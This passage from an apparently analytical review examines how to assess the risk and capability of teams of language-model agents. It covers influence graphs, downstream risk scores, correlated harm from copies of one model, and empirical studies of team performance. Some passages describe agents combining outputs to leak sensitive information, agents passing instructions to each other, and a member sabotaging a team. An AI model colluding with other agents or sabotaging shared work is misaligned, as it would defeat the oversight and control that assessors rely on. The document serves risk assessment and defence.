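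They also tried a defence in which the agents shared a record of the questions and answers so far, and any one agent could veto an answer. Without that record, an agent knows only its own part of the conversation and can't tell when its answer completes a set that together reveals sensitive information. The defence blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive questions, while harmless requests still succeeded 66% to 70% of the time. So links between agents can reduce a team's impact as well as increase it.

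Stricter limits on each agent may not be enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses agents that work in sequence, each with a limit on how much its output may reveal about its own private data. The sequence can leak much more than one would expect from these limits, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones passed on.

### Parisel's influence graph

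*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to calculate what an agent could affect through other agents. Parisel calls this "effective autonomy", but it is closer to reach as defined here, because it covers the actions available to an agent and doesn't measure how much people are involved.

The method starts with a tree of the company's resources. The whole company is at the top, followed by divisions, departments and teams, with individual resources at the bottom. The distance between actions on two different resources is

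distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for how sensitive the resources are, and the more sensitive of the two determines it. In Parisel's example, wire transfers belong to Finance and a software release manifest belongs to Engineering. Both departments are in the Operations division, at depth 1, and F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × ⅛, or about 0.22. If the smallest shared unit were one level higher, the distance would be four times as large. Sensitivity can at most double it, so a resource's place in the company always matters more.

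The next step is to draw arrows between agents. There is an arrow from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold:

- they "meet", which means that U can write to something V can read, or that the two can message each other directly;
- the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read is at least a threshold θ, which the company chooses.

If the agents can message each other, all of their actions count under the second condition. Such agents can influence each other in both directions, because even a reply may contain instructions.

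Parisel sets θ at about 0.22 in the example. One agent can write to the wire transfers and to a queue of signing authorisations. Another can read that queue and the release manifest. Both agents have access to the queue, and the distance from the wire transfers to the manifest equals θ, so there is an arrow from the first agent to the second.

An agent's effective autonomy is the set of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. The payments agent's own two actions are both in Finance, about 0.05 apart. Its effective autonomy also includes reading the release manifest, which raises the greatest distance between actions in the set to about 0.22. If the second agent had an arrow to a third, the payments agent's effective autonomy would include the third agent's actions too.

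The company also limits how far apart the actions in one agent's set may be. Each agent is well within the example's limit of 0.5, but the pair fails a separate check for collusion. The queue can authorise access to the manifest, so the payments agent influences the second agent and also controls an approval that the second agent needs.

Parisel warns that effective autonomy measures exposure. An arrow doesn't prove that one agent can command another or that any harm has happened along that path. For example, an agent that can comment on a ticket may influence whoever reads it, but it doesn't control everything the reader can do. The union of all reachable actions is deliberately cautious and is best used as a list of combinations to investigate.

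The method is not always cautious, though, and can miss the reader and the publisher. Suppose the reader can write only to a shared folder, and the publisher can read only that folder. The distance from the folder to itself is 0, so there is no arrow from the reader to the publisher unless θ is 0. If the publisher writes to the folder and the reader reads it instead, the formula compares the website, which the publisher can write to, with the records, which the reader can read. If these are far apart, there is an arrow, even though the records can't get out that way.

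| Link between the two agents | Can they disclose the records? | Spera's pooled test | Parisel's graph, if the website and records are far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Flags them | No arrow |
| Reader writes to a folder that the publisher reads | Yes | Flags them | No arrow |
| Publisher writes to a folder that the reader reads | No | Flags them | Arrow from publisher to reader |
| Direct messages | Yes | Flags them | Arrows both ways |

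Comparing all the agents' actions whenever they meet, as Parisel already does for direct messages, would fix the second row. An assessor could deal with the third row by checking which way the information would have to travel.

Parisel also notes that the model has no concept of time or order, and that reading a file and deleting it have a distance of 0 because both involve the same resource. Parisel leaves open whether members' individual distances can be used to bound what a coalition can do, which is nearly the same question as whether an aggregation rule for reach exists. The example company is invented, and Parisel leaves testing the warnings' precision to future work.

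### Risk that spreads downstream

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, also use a graph, but they track what happens when an agent fails. Their framework is for financial institutions and begins with a risk score for each agent:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the greatest harm a wrong output could do, rated from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the total score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool adds between 0.5, for reading internal data, and 5, for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. An agent that executes trades, with I = 10, A = 5 and T = 13, scores 35.2 out of a possible 38.

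The cap on T prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One example agent scores only 9.2 overall with 60 read-only tools, which would add up to 30 without the cap. But the cap also gives 40 read-only tools the same T as four irreversible ones, and a fifth irreversible tool does not raise T.

In the graph, an arrow runs from each agent to those that use its output. If an agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent downstream, however many steps away. Each blocked agent's risk score rises by 15 for every failed agent upstream and by 5 for every blocked one. When the trading agent fails, the score of an agent that monitors position limits rises from 20 to 35. An agent that formats reports has one failed and two blocked agents upstream, so its score rises from 4.8 to 29.8.

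The formatter's score rises by 25 and the monitor's by only 15, although the monitor's impact score is 7 and the formatter's is 3. The increase reflects how many troubled agents are upstream and is a poor guide to how much harm the affected agent could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj use the increase only as a measure of severity, and it doesn't affect which agents the system blocks.

The framework doesn't produce a score for the collective. If no agent fails, every agent keeps the score it had alone, so combining the reader and the publisher would add no risk to either score. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that agents can each pass their own tests and still produce an unintended result together, but their formula doesn't measure this.

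The only test of the framework was a simulation of 17 agents with synthetic data and no language models. When the trading agent was made to fail, the system blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. This shows that the code follows the blocking rule, which had already been proved to have this result. The test doesn't show whether 15 and 5 are the right penalties or whether real failures spread along these arrows.

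### Many copies of one model

Agents can also do harm together without any link between them. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent use the same online service, and each sends it a burst of requests in 1% of minutes. The service goes down if it gets more than 50 bursts in a minute.

If the copies act independently, the service gets about 10 bursts in an average minute and practically never gets more than 50. If they all react to the same event, such as a news report, there are no bursts in 99% of minutes and 1,000 in the rest. The service then goes down in about 14 minutes a day. Each copy sends the same number of requests in both cases, and only the timing differs. Copies of one model are more likely to act together, just as they are more likely to share errors.

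No simple rule gives the combined harm of two groups both when each is below such a threshold and when each is above it. Two groups that send 30 bursts each are harmless separately but take the service down if they act in the same minute, so adding their separate harms gives too low a total. If each group sends 60 bursts, either can take the service down alone, but together they cause only one outage, so the sum is too high. A superadditive rule also fails in this second case, because it requires the combined harm to be at least twice that of one outage.

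An assessor could estimate the danger by showing many copies the same event in a test environment and counting how many react at once. They would also need to know how much load the service can handle and who else uses it. Ten companies might each run 30 copies of the same model and correctly conclude that their own copies can't overload the service, even though the service would go down if one news report set off all 300.

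## Do member scores predict how groups perform?

If an aggregation rule is right, an assessor should be able to predict a team's performance from its members' scores. Several experiments with language-model agents can be used to check this, but they measure task performance, usually the share of tasks a team solves, which is at best a proxy for agenticness. For example, a team may solve more tasks than any of its members but be no more autonomous, because a person still approves every step.

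### The same models in five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and an architecture. They released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. Apart from the single agent, there are four architectures:

- independent, where three agents work separately and software joins their outputs without comparing them;
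- centralised, where an orchestrator gives work to three agents and checks it;
- decentralised, where three agents debate and settle on an answer;
- hybrid, which adds some direct messages between agents to the centralised design.

All configurations had the same tools, prompts and total budget of reasoning tokens, so the members of a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

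| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with the worst and best team architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.318 | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.522 | −14.9% to −2.1% |
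| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 0.568 | −70.0% to −39.1% |

In these comparisons, each team consisted of copies of one model. The members' minimum, maximum and average scores are therefore equal, so all three rules predict no change. The mean change was −0.3%, close to this prediction, but the standard deviation was 37.5 percentage points.

The gains and losses depended on whether the work could be divided. On a finance question, one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. A typical PlanCraft task, by contrast, takes three steps: look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

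How the teams were organised also mattered. On PlanCraft, hybrid teams succeeded 34.6% of the time, compared with 17.0% for independent teams with the same models and tasks.

### What the regression can show

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation to all 260 results. They judged it by its cross-validated R², the share of variation in success rates it explains in configurations left out of the fitting.

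| Predictors in the equation | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|
| Model capability, number of tools, number of agents | 0.360 |
| The same, plus measures of coordination | 0.363 |
| The same, plus the single-agent success rate | 0.358 |
| The same, plus interactions between predictors | 0.373 |

The last equation has 16 more parameters than the first and explains about one percentage point more of the variation. Its R² had a standard deviation of 0.170 between rounds of cross-validation, so a gain of 0.013 is very weak evidence that it predicts better. It also does worst of the four on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Kim and colleagues say it does best, but it has the highest value, and lower values are better.

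The members' advantage appears even larger in the weights. The predictors are standardised, so each weight is roughly the change in success rate when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages.

| Predictor | Weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent success rate | 0.250 | 0.102 to 0.397 |
| Number of tools | 0.166 | 0.095 to 0.236 |
| Model capability | 0.126 | 0.033 to 0.218 |
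| Error amplification | 0.014 | −0.047 to 0.074 |
| Message density | −0.013 | −0.059 to 0.033 |
| Extra work from coordination | 0.011 | −0.033 to 0.056 |
| Efficiency | −0.011 | −0.072 to 0.051 |
| Redundancy | 0.006 | −0.038 to 0.050 |

By these figures, model capability matters about nine times as much as any coordination measure. That would support aggregation rules, but I shouldn't rely on this comparison.

 

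The comparison is biased against organisation because Kim and colleagues gave each coordination measure one value per architecture and used it on every benchmark. Centralised teams gained 80.8% on finance and lost 50.3% on PlanCraft, but a single value can't reflect both, so the effects largely cancel. The weights of the individual coordination measures also mean very little, because the equation has five of them and data from five architectures can separate at most four effects.

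The share of variation that capability explains also depends on which models the researchers tested, and theirs ranged from 42 to 71 on a general index of model capability. If they had tested only models of similar strength, capability would have explained much less of the variation and organisation relatively more, so no experiment can give a fixed percentage for how much members matter in general.

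Kim and colleagues' best-known practical finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this ceiling is the negative interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents, which has a p-value of 0.105 after they allow for similarities among results from the same benchmark. They call the ceiling their most robust result because the single-agent success rate remains significant in the same check (p = 0.004). But that rate's positive weight (0.250) means only that success rates are higher where single agents do well, and some such relation is built in because a fifth of the configurations are single agents.

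The ceiling is still plausible. On 20 software repair tasks, GPT-5 nano solved 5% alone and 35% in a centralised team of copies of itself, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% alone and 70% in such a team. With so few tasks, each figure is uncertain by about 20 points.

The equation did better at choosing an architecture than at predicting a score. It picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations from the same six benchmarks, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that used only capability. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research, the equation wrongly picked the hybrid design for all three.

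All three newer models had the same capability index of 75, yet their single-agent success rates were 45%, 36% and 34%. Their best teams scored 48%, 50% and 48%. In this small sample, single-agent success rates did not predict which model would make the best team.

### Do errors multiply seventeenfold?

Kim and colleagues report "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every time would have only 1.87 times their failure rate. The factor of 17.2 therefore can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents.

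The 17.2 is a trace-level measure. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens in the agents' records and describe it as the extra work that coordination failures cause. They also define a task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in their paper imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones.

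In the regression, the trace-level measure has a weight of 0.014 and a p-value of 0.658. Its interaction with the single-agent success rate is significant (p = 0.022), so the regression doesn't rule out a connection with performance. But that term also relies on one value per architecture.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a limit that looks as if it conflicts with the 17.2. Suppose n agents each do a separate subtask, each fails with probability p, and any one failure ruins the result. If failures are independent, the team's failure rate divided by one agent's is

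A = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p ≤ n

If three agents each err independently with probability p = 0.1, and any one error makes the team fail, the team fails 27.1% of the time. That is 2.71 times the rate for a single agent, so A = 2.71. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, A falls to about 1.43. Kim and colleagues' independent teams had three agents, so A would be at most 3, well below 17.2.

The limit and the 17.2 don't conflict, because the limit applies to failure rates and the 17.2 isn't a ratio of failure rates. Banu warns against putting Kim and colleagues' figures directly into the formula, but still describes them as ratios of failure rates, which is how Kim and colleagues define their other measure. The two papers agree only that teams with a central check amplify errors less than teams without one.

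Banu's formula applies only to chains like the ones Kremer modelled, in which every agent has to succeed. If one success were enough, A would be 0.01 for the same three agents.

### Teams with unequal members

The most useful evidence for choosing between the rules comes from mixed teams. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four different models in a team, let them discuss each question for four rounds and took a majority vote. They also tested each model alone. Each benchmark had 100 questions, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

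| Benchmark | Lowest member | Average | Highest member | Team | Same members, four ways of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 69.0 | 77.3 | 86.5 | 86 | 83 to 87 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 53.5 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 76 | 73 to 80 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 32.5 | 38.3 | 52.0 | 51 | 44 to 51 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.5 | 17.6 | 29.0 | 28 | 14 to 31 |
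| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 33.5 | 51.0 | 73.5 | 63 | 61 to 71 |

The maximum rule predicts the team's score well on these five benchmarks. It is off by 3 points on average, compared with 10.5 for the averaging rule and 20.6 for the weakest-link rule, and it is within 2 points on four of the five.

This is compatible with the paper's title and its headline finding that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%, because that finding compares teams with a much higher standard, the score a team would get if it always followed whichever member was right on each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, that score would be 47.5%, while the best single model scored 29%. Pappu and colleagues show that teams waste much of their members' combined knowledge, but a team can do this and still match its best member.

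The last column shows how the same four models scored when they worked together in different ways. On Humanity's Last Exam, a vote without discussion scored 14%, below the members' average. Open discussion scored 28%, and discussion in which members could abstain scored 31%. The maximum rule is therefore about right for a team that discusses its answers, but it greatly overestimates a team that only votes. On MMLU Pro the method made little difference, and with 100 questions, gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

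Tasks without an easily recognised answer gave a different result. Pappu and colleagues had teams rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and gave one member of each team the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. That member's own ranking had an average error of about 15, but the team's error was about 25. Telling the others who the expert was didn't help. When all four members had the expert information, the team's error was about 16, so discussion alone didn't cause the larger error.

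The other members tended to propose compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that did this more often performed worse. The team still did at least as well as its average member. Larger teams did worse relative to the expert, even though the highest member score stayed the same. When one member tried to sabotage the ranking, the team's result barely suffered, which is evidence against the weakest-link rule. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are old models, and newer ones may defer to an expert more readily.

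Sun and colleagues' mixed pairs also scored between their members' average and their better member's score. Neither experiment supports adding members' scores to predict the group's, though these tasks were unlikely to, since two models that both answer a question correctly still get credit for only one correct answer.

### When position matters more than the scores

Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Four of them combined GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-5 nano, so all four had the same lowest and highest member scores.

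| Team | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 directs copies of GPT-5 nano | 19% |
| GPT-5 nano directs copies of GPT-5 | 21% |
| One GPT-5 and two GPT-5 nano debate | 51% |
| Two GPT-5 and one GPT-5 nano debate | 56% |

Neither the minimum nor the maximum member score can explain a range from 19% to 56%. The average can't explain it either, because the second team has mostly strong members but did far worse than the third, which has mostly weak ones. Across all 13 teams, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points below teams made only of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points above.

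The comparison with unmixed teams is less reliable. The paper gives different scores for the unmixed team in different places, so a mixed Claude team's 42% is 10 points better in one part and 1 point worse in another. The contrast among the four GPT-5 teams doesn't depend on the unmixed scores.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test of the weakest-link rule in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* They built a software team with five roles (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester) and had it write the game Snake. They started with a strong model in every role, then replaced one member at a time with a weaker model.

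Each of the five resulting teams has four strong members and one weak one. If we give each model one general score, the teams have the same minimum, maximum, average and sum. Yet the project failed completely when the engineer was weak, and only lost some quality when another member was weak. A weak tester even reduced costs, because it sent less work back to the engineer. Scoring each model in each role could explain some of this, but the assessor would still have to know how much the project depends on each role.

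Xu and colleagues then added more weak members and found that the damage multiplied, much as it does in Kremer's formula. The weakest-link rule would score these groups too high.

The evidence for multiplication is thin. The researchers added weak members one at a time in a fixed order, with the engineer fourth. The first team only reproduces the single-member result, and the last two have a completion rate of zero because they include the weak engineer. That leaves two teams for the main test of the completion rate, each with about ten runs of one simple game. The multiplied numbers also come from running the full team with one member replaced, so an assessor with only solo scores couldn't have made the prediction.

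### What would improve the prediction?

An assessor can start by scoring members on the kind of task the group will do. When Kim and colleagues replaced the general capability index with each model's average single-agent success on their six benchmarks, the cross-validated R² rose from 0.373 to 0.413. The two measures correlated at only 0.45. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that some mid-sized models made better teams on simulated wildfire tasks than larger models with excellent scores in coding and mathematics. Better organisation improved performance by roughly similar proportions across the eight models tested.

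Knowing which members make the same mistakes also helps. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams chosen for both individual quality and low overlap in errors consistently beat teams chosen for quality alone. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), teams that mixed three model families agreed less than teams from one family and had a higher ceiling on their effective size. The ceiling rose from about 1.2 agents to 1.9 on hard general-knowledge questions and from 1.7 to 2.9 on hard arithmetic problems, so even a mixed team of 30 was worth fewer than three agents that make mistakes independently.

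*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that diversity often reduced the accuracy of language-model teams, and that flat teams did better than hierarchical ones on reasoning tasks.

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for predicting a group from its members. For agents that exchange messages about whether a claim is true, it predicts how many must start out right for the group to reach the truth. The prediction uses measurements of a single agent, completed before the group ran, and the number of sources each member reads. But the measurements describe how an agent responds to other agents' messages, which an ordinary solo score leaves out, and the number of sources is part of the group's topology.

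### Human groups

According to *Superminds Test* (2026), Woolley and colleagues showed in 2010 that a single factor predicts how well a group of people does across varied tasks. This factor depends more on the members' social sensitivity and how they interact than on their individual ability. If the same is true of AI agents, solo scores leave out much of what makes a team good. *Superminds Test* therefore tests societies of AI agents directly as groups.

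Bates and Gupta critiqued this work in 2017, and Riedl and colleagues pooled many studies of the question in 2021. Bell's 2007 meta-analysis looked at the minimum, maximum and average ability of team members, the same three summaries the aggregation rules use.

Pappu and colleagues' review of research on human teams suggests that teams reliably match their best member when they know who that is. Otherwise they usually beat only their average member.

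### An experiment that would decide between the rules

None of these studies varied the members and the arrangement independently while also measuring agenticness. A better experiment would begin with five models whose solo scores on the same tasks are well spread out, say 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. Each model would have the tools and information it will later have in the team. The researchers could then choose teams for which the rules disagree:

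| Members' solo scores | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 35, 35, 80 | 35 | 50 | 80 |
| 20, 65, 65 | 20 | 50 | 65 |
| 20, 50, 80 | 20 | 50 | 80 |

If the averaging rule is right, all four teams will do equally well. The first team will do best if the weakest-link rule is right and worst if the maximum rule is right. To test the additive rule, the researchers would also need teams of different sizes and a performance measure without an upper limit, such as the number of distinct bugs found.

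Next, they would run each team as a chain, as a vote and under an orchestrator, and rotate the members through the roles. Any rule based only on member scores predicts that these changes make no difference. If the maximum member score fits every team with an orchestrator and the product of the scores fits every chain, an assessor could pick a rule from a short list according to the team's arrangement. If results still vary widely within one arrangement, that list won't be enough.

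With 100 tasks per team and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two teams has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which would leave many of the comparisons unclear. With 800 tasks per team, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, but testing four teams in three arrangements would then take 9,600 runs, even without rotating roles. The researchers should also record which members fail on the same tasks, since shared errors can make different arrangements look alike.

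Finally, they would repeat the comparison for each dimension, with a measure that fits it:

| Dimension | What to measure for each member and each team |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The share of consequential actions that go ahead without a person's approval |
| Goal complexity | Success when the goal changes partway and nobody supplies the subtasks |
| Planning horizon | The longest task completed half the time, and separately whether the team prepares for later steps |
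| Impact | The systems it can change in a sandbox, and the forbidden outcomes it can bring about |

The results may well differ from row to row. For instance, a team could match its best member on goal complexity, while its autonomy depends entirely on where the researchers put the approval point. Measuring only the share of tasks solved would hide that difference.
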